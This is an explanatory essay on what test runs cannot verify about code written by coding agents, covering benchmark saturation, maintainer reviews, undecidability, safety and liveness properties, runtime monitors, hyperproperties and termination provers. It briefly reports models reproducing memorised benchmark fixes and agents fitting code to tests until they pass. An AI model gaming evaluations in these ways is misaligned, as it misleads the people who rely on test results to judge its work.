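# What execution-based feedback cannot verify in code agents

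## Test runs as feedback for coding agents

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to write and change software. The model proposes an edit or a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as text. Much of the information an agent gets about its work is execution-based feedback, which comes from running the code and includes outputs, test results, error messages, and time and memory used. This feedback immediately exposes many mistakes, such as a wrong total or a crash on start-up. It is much harder to determine by running a program whether it halts on every input, whether its threads ever interfere with one another, whether an attacker can get in, and how much time and memory it needs in the worst case.

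*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses "harness" for the software around the model: its tools, memory, permission limits and sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment where the agent's code runs, usually with limits on time and memory.

### The loop

Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, divides the agent's work into three phases: gather context, take action, and verify results. Its example of verifying results is running the tests. The phases are easiest to follow in a small example, which later sections will also use.

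Suppose that users of a web service submit jobs, such as converting a document to PDF. A developer asks an agent to write the job queue, which holds the jobs until one of several worker threads is free to run them. (Threads are strands of one program that run at the same time and share its memory.) The agent reads the existing code, writes the queue, and adds a test:

```python
def test_all_jobs_run():
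    done = []
    q = JobQueue(workers=4)
    for n in range(100):
        q.submit(lambda n=n: done.append(n))
    q.wait(timeout=5)
    assert sorted(done) == list(range(100))
```

Each of the 100 jobs only writes its own number into a list. The agent runs the test in the sandbox and gets back an exit status, the number a program returns to the operating system to indicate how it ended. Zero means success, but here the status is 1. The printed output shows that the assertion on the last line failed because the list was empty where the test expected the numbers 0 to 99. An error trace gives the file, the line and the chain of calls that led there. From this the agent can work out that the four workers started before any job had arrived, found the queue empty and quit. It rewrites the worker to wait for a job, runs the test again, gets exit status 0, and stops.

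Anthropic's *Agent loop* describes the same cycle in general form. The model requests tool calls, uses their results in its next evaluation, and repeats this until it returns a final answer. These results add text to the prompt. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt grows with the conversation, that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

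The model usually decides when to stop. For ordinary interactive use, Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes Claude as stopping when it judges that it has finished or needs more context. That judgement can be badly wrong. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports on 1,750 agent runs over 50 tasks with four models. One model submitted work in all of its trials, and an external check accepted 44% of it.

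### Input, run and oracle

A test consists of an input, a run and an oracle. In the example, the input is 100 jobs and a setting of four workers. The run is one execution of the program on that input. The oracle is whatever determines whether that run was correct. Here it is the assertion on the last line, but in other tests it can be a reference program or the absence of a crash.

The agent's queue still has a bug. A worker looks at the first job in the queue and then removes it in a separate step. If two workers both look before either removes anything, both will run job 17, and the second removal will discard job 18. The test's oracle would catch this, because the list would contain 17 twice and lack 18. But the collision requires a particular interleaving, the order in which the threads carry out their steps, and the test passed because the order in this run was harmless.

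A sandbox records the exit status, the printed output, the files that the program changed, and often the running time and peak memory. Extra instrumentation can record more, such as which lines of code ran. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes efficiency measures that researchers build from these records, including running time, peak memory and memory summed over time, each as a ratio to the value for a human-written solution. These measures can be noisy. In one measurement that Kadam cites, running time varied by 12% between runs, while the count of processor instructions varied by 0.03%.

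Test output describes only the run that took place, not inputs that nobody supplied or interleavings of concurrent operations that did not occur. When the sandbox kills a program at its time limit, the log doesn't show whether the program would have finished a second later or never. If one user's job reads another user's file, the tests still pass unless an assertion covers that read.

Jarmak describes how a reviewer can see that the tests pass and the change is compact, but may still be unable to tell from the record whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters. Fu and colleagues list oracle adequacy and verification beyond executable feedback among the field's open problems.

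### Five requirements on the job queue

The developer who asked for the queue would want at least five things from it, one for each kind of property at issue.

| Requirement | Kind of property | An ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Each job's code halts | Termination: every run, on every allowed input, comes to an end | Convert three sample documents and fail if any of them takes longer than ten seconds. |
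| Every submitted job eventually runs | Liveness: something good eventually happens | Submit 100 jobs, wait five seconds and look for 100 results. |
| No job runs twice | Correct concurrency: here, nothing bad happens under any interleaving (a safety property) | Start four workers, let each job add one to its own counter, and check that no counter exceeds one. |
| No user can read another's job | Security: the rule holds even against someone who picks inputs in order to break it | Log in as one user, request another user's job by its number and expect a refusal. |
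| Memory stays proportional to the queue | Resource bound: a limit on time or memory for all inputs of a given size | Submit 10,000 jobs and check that peak memory stays under 200 megabytes. |

These tests are reasonable, but each leaves much of its requirement unchecked. The three sample documents don't include one with a circular reference that makes the converter loop forever. The five-second wait replaces "eventually" with a deadline, so a correct but slow queue fails the test, while a queue that loses a job only after a week of uptime passes. The refusal shows that one route to the other user's document is blocked, but the document may still be reachable through a search page or a log file.

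The memory test has a less obvious flaw. If the queue keeps the result of every finished job in a list and never clears it, its memory use grows with the total number of jobs submitted, when it should depend on the number waiting. A test that submits all its jobs in one burst can easily miss the difference, because at the peak the two numbers are nearly the same.

### One signal, three uses

Test results guide the agent while it works, as they did above, and they are also used in training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. For code, the score often comes from running tests, and Kadam lists test rewards among the usual training signals.

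The third use is grading. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for this kind of work, takes its problems from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but sees none of the tests used for grading. It solves the problem only if its change passes every test in two sets: tests that failed on the old code, and regression tests that already passed.

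Hiding the tests makes it harder for an agent to write code to fit them, but a test run still can't reveal a bug that no test triggers. For example, a queue might occasionally run a job twice because of a bad interleaving. If no test happens to hit that interleaving, the agent, the trainer and the benchmark all miss the bug because they all rely on test runs. The agent has no reason to revise the code, the trainer rewards it exactly as it would a correct version, and the benchmark counts the problem as solved.

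### Scores near the ceiling

This matters more now that agents pass most tests, because fewer visible mistakes are left to work on first. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems vetted by human experts. According to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by Vals AI, a company that runs benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 led on September 1, 2026 with 97.00%, ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20%. The agents' only tool was a command line. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated. Kadam's review of 628 studies of generated code quality cites the same 97.00% and concludes that tests nearly every model passes cannot show whose code is better.

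OpenAI had already stopped reporting the benchmark on February 23, 2026, for two reasons. First, its engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve consistently, and judged that 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description. In one, the tests import a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails with an import error. The second reason was contamination. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks.

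The audit's 59.4% comes to 82 problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. The leading score of 97.00% leaves only 15 failures in the whole set, so the leader must have passed at least 67 of those 82. Memorization probably explains part of this. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled, from a project's release notes, a parameter that the hidden tests required but the description did not clearly ask for. The last few points on SWE-bench Verified are therefore poor evidence of better code.

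The recommended successor, SWE-bench Pro, poses longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8, 2026. Some of the faults were again tests that reject correct work, which lowers scores. Others were tests too thin to catch an incomplete fix, which raises them. Human reviewers found thin tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review by AI agents under human supervision found them in 4.1%. Thin tests are the more worrying fault for anyone who relies on a pass, because the result doesn't show that the test was thin.

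In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by now an old model. The agent passed the maintainers' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, including four that had passed all the tests, and found none that a project could merge as it stood. The four that passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, for tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours, though METR calls these estimates very rough. Most of their defects were missing tests, poor documentation and formatting, which matter to maintainers but have little to do with how a program behaves. However, one of the four passed the tests even though it got the core function wrong.

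METR published a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, in March 2026. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that awaits review.) Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those, so METR scaled its figures to that baseline. After scaling, the acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test-based score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the passing changes.

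The maintainers' reasons ranged from style, to damage to other code, to failure to fix the issue. Only the last two are faults in behaviour that the passing tests missed. The agents also had one attempt each and no chance to answer comments, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems. However, the maintainers may have missed some faults because they read the code without running tests or automatic checks, which makes a rare interleaving or a slow memory leak easy to overlook.

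The newest model in that study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark that covers later models, publishes a basic score that leaves out taste and design, and a strict score that adds a judge's verdict on taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench*, reports a basic score of 46.5% and a strict score of 29.1% for Claude Fable 5. Of the four models listed, GPT-5.5 has the highest basic score, 56.8%, and the lowest strict score, 15.9%.

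## What a finite set of runs can settle in theory

Better tests would have caught some of the faults that maintainers found in code that passed its tests, but other faults would go undetected however many tests of the same kind were added. A run refutes a requirement if something that happens in the run violates it. There are three reasons testers may never see a refuting run.

Some requirements are impossible to refute with a finite run. For example, a job queue may be required to run every submitted job eventually. A job that has waited an hour, or even a year, may still run in the next minute, so no log, however long, can show a violation. More testing doesn't help, so the developer needs either a proof or a different requirement, such as a deadline.

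Other requirements can be refuted by a run, but only by a rare one, such as a run in which two workers take the same job. Running the program more times makes it more likely that such a run will occur, and so does using a tool that steers the program towards unusual interleavings.

A refuting run can also be easy to produce but go undetected because no oracle checks for the violation. Suppose the queue saves every user's documents in a folder that all users can open. Every run that saves a document then breaks the rule, but the tests still pass because no assertion checks the folder's permissions. Repeating the same tests would not reveal the fault, however many times they ran, but adding an assertion about the permissions would.

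### Turing's and Rice's theorems

It would be convenient to have a tool that reads any program and reports whether it halts. The halting problem is to decide this for every program and every input, and no program can solve it. The proof is short. Suppose that someone has written a function `halts(p, x)` that always returns, with `True` if program `p` halts on input `x` and `False` if it doesn't. Then anyone could write this:

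```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

The function `contrary` takes the text of a program, uses `halts` to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` is given its own text, it loops forever if `halts` returns `True` and finishes if `halts` returns `False`. The result from `halts` is wrong in both cases, so `halts` cannot exist.

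Textbooks and popular accounts usually credit the theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) collects such statements and examines whether they are accurate.

The theorem applies to every mechanical method, including coding agents, whatever model they use. But it rules out only a method that is right about all programs. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on more than two thousand C programs for which the right answer is known.

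Rice's theorem extends the result about halting to every property that depends only on which output a program gives for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. No program can decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. Equivalence to a given reference program is one example.

Sultan and colleagues also list memory safety and the unreachability of error states under Rice's theorem. Strictly, the theorem covers only what a program computes, and these two properties also depend on how it runs, so they need a separate argument. For error states, the argument uses a program that calls some harmless program `p` and then crashes. This larger program reaches the crash exactly if `p` halts, so a tool that could always decide whether a program reaches a crash would also solve the halting problem.

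The LessWrong article *Rice's theorem* notes that the theorem doesn't apply to questions about the run itself, such as whether a program halts within five steps, which anyone can settle by running it for five steps. The theorem also allows one-sided procedures, such as testing, which always confirm in finite time that a program has a given property but may run forever if it doesn't.

### What a run can confirm and what it can refute

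If a deterministic program halts on a particular input, running it for long enough will confirm that it does. If it doesn't halt, the run never ends, so waiting never settles the question. With threads, a run confirms halting only for the interleaving that occurred. A single run that reaches an error state refutes the claim that a program never reaches one, but no number of error-free runs can confirm that claim while there are still inputs to try.

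Logicians classify such differences using the arithmetical hierarchy, which Kim (2024) sets out for programs in *Program Synthesis is $\Sigma_3^0$-Complete*. It starts from statements that a computer can check in a bounded time, such as "program p has halted on input x after t steps". Larger claims put "there is" or "for all" in front of such a statement. A claim that needs only "there is" is $\Sigma_1^0$, and one that needs only "for all" is $\Pi_1^0$. "There is … for all" gives $\Sigma_2^0$, and "for all … there is" gives $\Pi_2^0$. Consecutive quantifiers of the same kind count as one, so "for all inputs, all interleavings and all steps" is still $\Pi_1^0$.

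A problem is in the level $\Sigma_1^0$ exactly if some procedure confirms every true case in finite time, and in the level $\Pi_1^0$ exactly if some procedure refutes every false case in finite time. A problem in both levels is decidable. A problem is complete for a level if every other problem at that level translates into it, which makes it one of the hardest there. The halting problem is $\Sigma_1^0$-complete.

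"Halts on every input" is harder. It has the form "for every input there is a step at which the program has halted", and Kim gives its level as $\Pi_2^0$-complete. *Degrees of Undecidability in Rewriting* (2009) gives the same level for machines that may start in the middle of a computation as well as from a clean start. A finite set of runs alone cannot confirm such a claim, because some inputs remain untried, or refute it, because a run that hasn't halted yet may still halt.

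Completeness implies the stronger result that no procedure can confirm all the true cases, and none can refute all the false ones, even if it reads the program's text as well as running it. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (2015) notes that the levels of the hierarchy are strictly nested and that a $\Pi_2^0$-complete problem lies outside $\Sigma_2^0$. It therefore lies outside both $\Sigma_1^0$ and $\Pi_1^0$, which $\Sigma_2^0$ contains. Some individual programs can still be settled without running them. Reading `while True: pass` is enough to see that it never halts, and a termination prover can often show that a program always halts by finding a ranking function, a measure of the program's state that falls at every loop iteration and cannot fall forever.

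Time bounds behave in a similar way. A program has a polynomial time bound if there are constants $c$ and $k$ such that, for all inputs, it halts within $c \cdot n^k + c$ steps, where $n$ is the size of the input. This definition has the form "there is … for all". Spector (2011), in *Polynomial Turing machines*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, cites a 1979 theorem by Petr Hájek that deciding whether a program has such a bound is $\Sigma_2^0$-complete, and quotes Hájek's remark that the same holds for linear time. A finite set of measurements cannot refute the claim that a program has a polynomial time bound, because a larger constant will always accommodate them, and cannot confirm it, because the next larger input may take far longer.

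Sidles, in *Are runtime bounds in P decidable?*, reports a proof by Emanuele Viola that no algorithm can decide whether a program's running time grows at most as fast as $n^k$ for a given $k$, even when the program is known to run in polynomial time.

A test can refute a resource bound that states its constants. For example, "at most $5n^2 + 5$ steps on every input" is a $\Pi_1^0$ claim, so a single run that takes more steps refutes it. The developer of the job queue asked for memory proportional to the number of waiting jobs but gave no figure. No finite set of measurements can contradict that requirement, because the constant could always be larger. If the developer had asked for at most one megabyte plus 20 kilobytes per waiting job, a test could show that the code exceeds the limit.

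| Claim | Form | Level | What runs can do | Source for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts on this input | There is a step at which it has halted | $\Sigma_1^0$-complete | Confirm it | Kim |
| Never reaches an error state | For all inputs and steps, no error | $\Pi_1^0$ | Refute it | Kim's definition of the level |
| Halts on every input | For all inputs there is a step at which it has halted | $\Pi_2^0$-complete | Neither | Kim; *Degrees of Undecidability in Rewriting* |
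| Has some polynomial time bound | There is a bound that holds for all inputs | $\Sigma_2^0$-complete | Neither | Hájek, as cited by Spector |

Kim studies program synthesis, the search for a program that meets a specification, which is close to what a coding agent does. If the specification is a finite list of examples, deciding whether a suitable program exists is $\Sigma_1^0$-complete. A search could go through all possible programs, give each a little more running time in turn, and stop at the first one that gets every example right. If the program must be right on every input, the problem is $\Sigma_3^0$-complete, two levels higher. The same search would then have to check each candidate on all inputs, and that check is $\Pi_2^0$-complete. An agent that works towards a fixed test suite is solving the easier problem, even when its user wants a program that is right on every input.

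### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, sort requirements on a single run, whereas the hierarchy sorts claims about whole programs. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the program halts. A property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A safety property rules out some bad thing. The defining condition is that every violation happens at an identifiable point, after which nothing can repair it:

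$$\forall \sigma:\ \sigma \notin P \Rightarrow \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

Here $\sigma$ is a run, $\sigma_i$ is its first $i$ states, and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. Examples are deadlock freedom and mutual exclusion, which forbids two processes from being in a critical section at the same time.

A liveness property demands some good thing. Its condition is that, whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still come:

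$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \alpha\beta \in P$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is any finite beginning of a run. Termination and guaranteed service (every request eventually gets its response) are both liveness properties. A finite run never refutes a liveness property because, by the formula, every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies the property.

Many requirements mix safety and liveness. "Every submitted job runs exactly once" combines the safety property "no job runs twice" with the liveness property "every job runs at least once". Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but the argument also works in plain terms.

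Any property $P$ is the intersection of a safety property $S$ and a liveness property $L$. Let $S$ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in $P$. Then $S$ contains $P$, and it is a safety property because any run outside $S$ has a finite beginning with no continuation in $P$, and therefore none in $S$. Let $L$ contain all of $P$ and every run outside $S$, so that the runs in both $S$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$. To see that $L$ is a liveness property, take any finite beginning. If some continuation of it is in $P$, that continuation is also in $L$. If none is, all its continuations are outside $S$ and therefore in $L$.

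A failed run can therefore refute only the safety half of a requirement. Total correctness splits the same way, into partial correctness (the program never halts with a wrong result) and termination. A program that loops forever on every input is partially correct for any specification. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves, while proving liveness takes an argument that some quantity cannot fall forever.

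Test suites usually deal with termination by setting a time limit. But "halts within ten seconds" is a safety property. If the program is still running after ten seconds, it has violated the property, and nothing it does later can change that. A ten-second run therefore settles whether the property holds for a given input on a given machine.

A ten-second timeout is useful, but it doesn't test whether a program terminates, since a conversion that needs eleven seconds fails the test although it terminates. Users of a service often care about the deadline, since a job that finishes after a century is of no use to them. In that case the developer should state the deadline as the requirement. A single slow document would then show that the program doesn't meet it, but confirming by testing that the program does meet it would require trying every document the program could read in ten seconds.

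### When a monitor can reach a verdict

A monitor is a program that follows another program's run and reports whether the run meets a requirement. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, gives monitors three possible verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the run so far meets the requirement, "false" if no continuation does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. One of its examples is a rule that a certain bad event must not happen before the program has called its initialisation function. The verdict is false if the bad event comes first, true if the call comes first, and inconclusive until one of them happens.

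Bauer and colleagues argue that a scheme with only two verdicts is misleading, because a tester needs to know whether a requirement holds or has merely not been broken yet. An ordinary test suite has only two verdicts, and it returns exit status zero for both "true" and "inconclusive", so the agent or trainer that receives it cannot tell them apart.

For some requirements, a monitor may never reach a verdict. *Monitorability of $\omega$-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) credits Pnueli and Zaks with the first formal definition of when a monitor is worth running. In the version Bauer uses, a requirement is monitorable if every beginning of a run has some finite continuation that leads to a verdict of true or false. A beginning that guarantees success is "good", one that guarantees failure is "bad", and one from which no finite continuation leads to either verdict is "ugly".

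Every finite beginning of a run is "ugly" for the requirement "every request is eventually answered", meaning that no finite continuation can settle whether the requirement holds. An outstanding request may still be answered, so a monitor can never report a violation. It can't report success either, because even if every request so far has been answered, a later one may never be. A monitor for this requirement on the job queue would therefore report "inconclusive" for as long as the service ran.

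The distinction between monitorable and unmonitorable requirements doesn't match the one between safety and liveness. For example, "this run halts" is a liveness property, but it is monitorable because a halt confirms it. Bauer and colleagues show that some monitorable requirements are neither safety properties nor co-safety properties, for which every success can be confirmed after finitely many steps. An example would be "if a worker ever crashes, an alarm sounds at least once, before or after the crash". A run with no alarm breaks this rule if a worker crashes and satisfies it otherwise, but no finite part of the run can confirm either result, because an alarm or a crash could still come. The requirement is still monitorable, because an alarm at any point would settle it. Bauer also proves that no simple rule about the form of a requirement picks out the monitorable ones.

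### Requirements that compare several runs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) shows that judging each run by itself, the approach so far, isn't enough for some important security rules. Access control is still a rule about single runs. It requires every operation to match the rights of the user who requests it, so one run in which Bob opens Alice's document without permission is enough to show a violation. The common problem in testing access control is a missing oracle.

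Noninterference, a wider form of secrecy that Goguen and Meseguer introduced, requires that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance can observe. Suppose that Alice's document is secret and the queue shows Bob an estimated wait of 40 seconds. Nothing is wrong with that run by itself. But if a shorter document from Alice would have given Bob an estimate of 10 seconds, Bob has learned something about the document. Finding the leak requires comparing two runs that differ only in Alice's input.

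A hyperproperty is a property of a set of runs. Clarkson and Schneider call it k-safety if it takes at most $k$ finite runs to expose any violation. Observational determinism, a rule related to noninterference, is 2-safety. It requires that runs which look the same to an observer at the start continue to look the same. Clarkson and Schneider also prove that checking a k-safety rule on a system amounts to checking an ordinary safety property on $k$ copies of the system running side by side. Tests can therefore look for violations of observational determinism if somebody writes an oracle that compares pairs of runs. Other leaks take more than two runs to expose. If a system splits a password into ten shares and reveals a different one in each run, it takes ten runs to show that the system has revealed the whole password.

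No finite number of runs can refute certain other hyperproperties. One version of noninterference, for systems that make random choices, requires that for any two runs there is a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. If testers haven't seen this third run, it may not have come up yet. Another example is the requirement that the mean response time over all executions be below one second, because enough quick responses later could always bring the mean down. By contrast, a cap on the longest response time in each run is an ordinary safety property.

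Clarkson and Schneider also show that removing behaviour from a program can break a secrecy rule. Their example is a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing freely among the three. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the rule that they must not depend on it. If the system is changed to always output the secret, it produces only outputs that were allowed before, but each one now reveals the secret. Both versions pass a test that checks each output against the allowed values. A coding agent could make this kind of change if asked to make an unpredictable program deterministic.

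*Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the languages and algorithms that researchers have since developed for such rules, which cover more than secrecy. Checking robustness, for instance, also requires comparing runs to see how much the output changes when the input changes slightly.

### How much a hundred clean runs are worth

When refuting runs exist but are rare, statistics can put a number on what testing achieves. Suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then $N$ runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate:

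$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean runs, the bound is about 3%. If the queue failed in 3% or more of its runs, 100 runs in a row would be clean less than 5% of the time.

That is a weak guarantee for a service that runs all day. Suppose the two workers collide in one out of every 10,000 batches of jobs. Then 100 test runs will miss the collision 99% of the time, while a service that handles a million batches a day will have about 100 collisions daily. The developer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the collision at least once. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million clean runs.

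The bound also rests on assumptions that agents' tests often violate. The runs have to be independent, so running a deterministic test 100 times on the same input counts as one run. They also have to resemble real use, and a hundred tiny jobs on an idle sandbox are weak evidence about interleavings on a busy server. The program has to be fixed before the runs begin. If an agent edits its code until the tests pass, it has fitted the code to those tests, and the final pass is not a fresh sample. Finally, a "clean" run is one in which the oracle detected no failure, so the bound does not cover an unprotected folder that no test examines.

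Attackers are the most serious problem for this kind of reasoning, because they choose the inputs. Suppose the queue skips its permission check when the job number is one particular 64-bit value. A random job number has about a one in 18 quintillion chance of matching it. Three billion clean runs on random job numbers would give a bound of one in a billion, which is correct for such inputs, but an attacker who has read the source code could bypass the check with a single request. Researchers who study fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs, have more refined estimates of how much behaviour is still undiscovered, but these also depend on how the fuzzer generates its inputs.

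### Finite machines and small input domains

The theorems of Turing and Rice concern machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, and a deterministic program without outside input will repeat the same cycle forever if it returns to an earlier state. If such a program hasn't halted after $2^n$ steps, it never will, so halting is in principle decidable on every real machine.

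The objection is correct but of little practical use to testers. Just 16 bytes of memory can be in about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ states, and going through them at a billion per second would take about $10^{22}$ years. The job queue's test allows it 200 megabytes, which can be in far more states.

Watching for a repeated state could give an answer much sooner, because a program in a tight loop soon returns to an earlier state. Bauer and colleagues discuss why this seldom works, however, for someone observing a running system. Bounded model checking, which explores a system's runs up to a certain length, relies on repeated states. But a monitor usually has no upper limit on the number of states and can read only a few variables, so a repetition in their values doesn't show that the whole state has repeated. A program that reads the clock or the network can also leave a cycle when new input arrives.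 Watching for repeated states is useful when a tool has access to the complete state and there are few enough states to explore.

Finite memory also changes the question of whether a program halts. If a circular reference makes the document converter call itself endlessly, it will run out of memory on a real computer and crash. Strictly speaking, it has then halted, but a crash is not what the developer meant by asking for a converter that halts.

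Exhaustive testing can prove more. If a function takes a single byte, 256 runs cover every input. A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion inputs, which take about 72 minutes at a million runs per second. In terms of the arithmetical hierarchy, a finite set of inputs removes the "for all inputs" quantifier, so "halts on every input" becomes a finite number of claims of the form "halts on this input", each of which a run can confirm. If there is also a reference program to compare the outputs with, exhaustive testing proves the function correct.

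With two 32-bit numbers as input, though, the same test would take more than 580,000 years. The method works best for small, self-contained pieces such as arithmetic routines and character conversions, and an agent that writes one of these would do well to test it exhaustively. A job queue can't be tested this way because it accepts documents of any length in any order. Even if it had few possible inputs, each would allow many interleavings, so running every input once would still leave most of the program's behaviour untested.

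## Termination provers and language models compared

No test suite can try every pair of integers, but a short argument can settle whether this loop halts for all of them:

```python
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

Python's integers have no upper limit, so nothing overflows. If x starts at 5 and y at −3, subtracting a negative number makes x grow at first, to 8, 10 and then 11. Once y turns positive, x falls, and the loop stops after 9 rounds. If y starts at −1,000,000,000 instead, x follows the same pattern, but the loop takes 2,000,000,002 rounds.

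At ten million rounds a second, that takes more than three minutes. A sandbox with a one-minute limit kills the program when x has only increased. An agent that interprets the timeout as an infinite loop may start to repair code that always halts.

### One argument for every input

The value of a ranking function must not be able to fall forever, and with whole numbers a floor is enough to ensure this. If the value is at least 0 whenever a round starts, and each round lowers it by at least 1, there can be only finitely many rounds. (Fractions need more care, because 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on keep falling without ever reaching 0.)

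Neither x nor −y is a ranking function for this loop on its own, because x grows while y is negative, and −y decreases in every iteration but drops below 0 while the loop is still running. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this loop in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* to show how the two can be combined into the two-phase ranking function (−y, x).

- While y is 0 or less, −y is at least 0 and falls by 1 each round. This phase lasts at most −y + 1 rounds, counted from the starting value of y, whatever x does in the meantime.
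- Once y is 1 or more it stays positive, so x falls by at least 1 each round. This phase can't last more rounds than the value of x when it begins.

Both phases are finite for every starting pair, so the loop always halts. In general, a multiphase ranking function is a list of components. In every round, one component must be at least 0 and decrease, while all the components before it are negative and stay negative.

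No single linear function can do the same job. Such a function has the form $f = ax + by + c$, with fixed numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. One round replaces $x$ by $x - y$ and $y$ by $y + 1$, so the amount by which $f$ falls is

$$f(x, y) - f(x - y,\, y + 1) = ay - b.$$

This has to be positive for every $y$, because the loop may start with any $y$. If $a$ is positive, a very negative $y$ makes it negative, and if $a$ is negative, a very large $y$ does. So $a$ must be 0. The fall is then $-b$, so $b$ must be negative. But then $f = by + c$ drops below any lower bound as $y$ grows, even in states where $x$ is still above 0 and the loop continues.

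A lexicographic ranking function is another way to combine components. It compares them in order, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. In each round, the first component that changes must decrease, and all components must be at least 0 when the round starts. For this loop, the first component can be 1 − y while y is 0 or less and 0 afterwards, and the second can be x.

For every deterministic program that always halts, the number of rounds remaining is a ranking function. A prover has to find a ranking function that it can express and check.

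### How provers search

Most provers fix the form of the ranking function, called a template, and leave the numbers in it unknown. For a single linear function, the unknowns are $a$, $b$ and $c$. They must meet a requirement for all states, and a solver can't check the states one by one. For loops that use only linear arithmetic, Farkas' lemma removes the "for all". According to the lemma, a linear inequality follows from a consistent set of others exactly when it can be derived by multiplying them by non-negative numbers, adding them up and perhaps weakening the constant.

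In the second phase of the example, the prover can use the facts that $y \ge 1$ and that the new value of $x$ is $x' = x - y$. Adding these gives $x - x' \ge 1$, so $x$ falls by at least 1. The solver only has to find a few numbers, the coefficients of the function and the multipliers in the sum. According to Li and colleagues, Podelski and Rybalchenko turned this idea into a complete method for finding linear ranking functions of linear loops, and Leike and Heizmann extended it to multiphase and lexicographic templates. If no coefficients work, as is the case here for a single linear function, the template is ruled out, but the loop may still terminate. The prover then tries other templates until it succeeds or runs out of time.

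Terminator, a prover for systems code, collects several functions without having to combine them into one. It checks that for any two moments in a run, at least one function was 0 or more at the earlier moment and is lower at the later one. In the example, −y and x are enough. If y was 0 or less at the earlier moment, −y is lower at the later one, and otherwise x is.

A transition invariant is a relation that covers every pair of an earlier and a later state in a run. Terminator builds one from a finite collection of functions, none of which can keep falling forever, so that at least one function falls between the two states of every pair. Ramsey's theorem, a result in combinatorics, shows that an infinite run can't satisfy this condition, because the same function would have to keep falling along an infinite series of states. Comparing only neighbouring states wouldn't be enough. A program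 that alternates between the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lowers one of its two numbers at every step but never stops. It fails the check on all pairs because states two steps apart are identical, so neither number has fallen. Terminator builds its collection by repeatedly looking for a stretch of a run that the current functions don't cover and finding a function for it.

Size-change analysis suits recursive functions. A function that merges two sorted lists calls itself with one list shorter and the other unchanged. An endless chain of calls would have to shorten at least one of the lists infinitely often, which is impossible. The analysis records only which arguments shrink at each call and ignores the conditions in the code. It therefore takes little computation for programs over lists and trees, but this simple form of the analysis cannot prove that the x and y loop terminates, because x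 grows at first and y rises past zero.

Two of the best-known termination provers are AProVE, from RWTH Aachen, and UAutomizer, from the University of Freiburg. AProVE translates the program into a simpler system of integer transitions. UAutomizer picks one path that might go on forever and proves that it can't. It then generalises the proof to every other path the same argument covers, removes all of these paths, and picks another from those left. If no path remains, the program always halts.

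### Proving that a loop never ends

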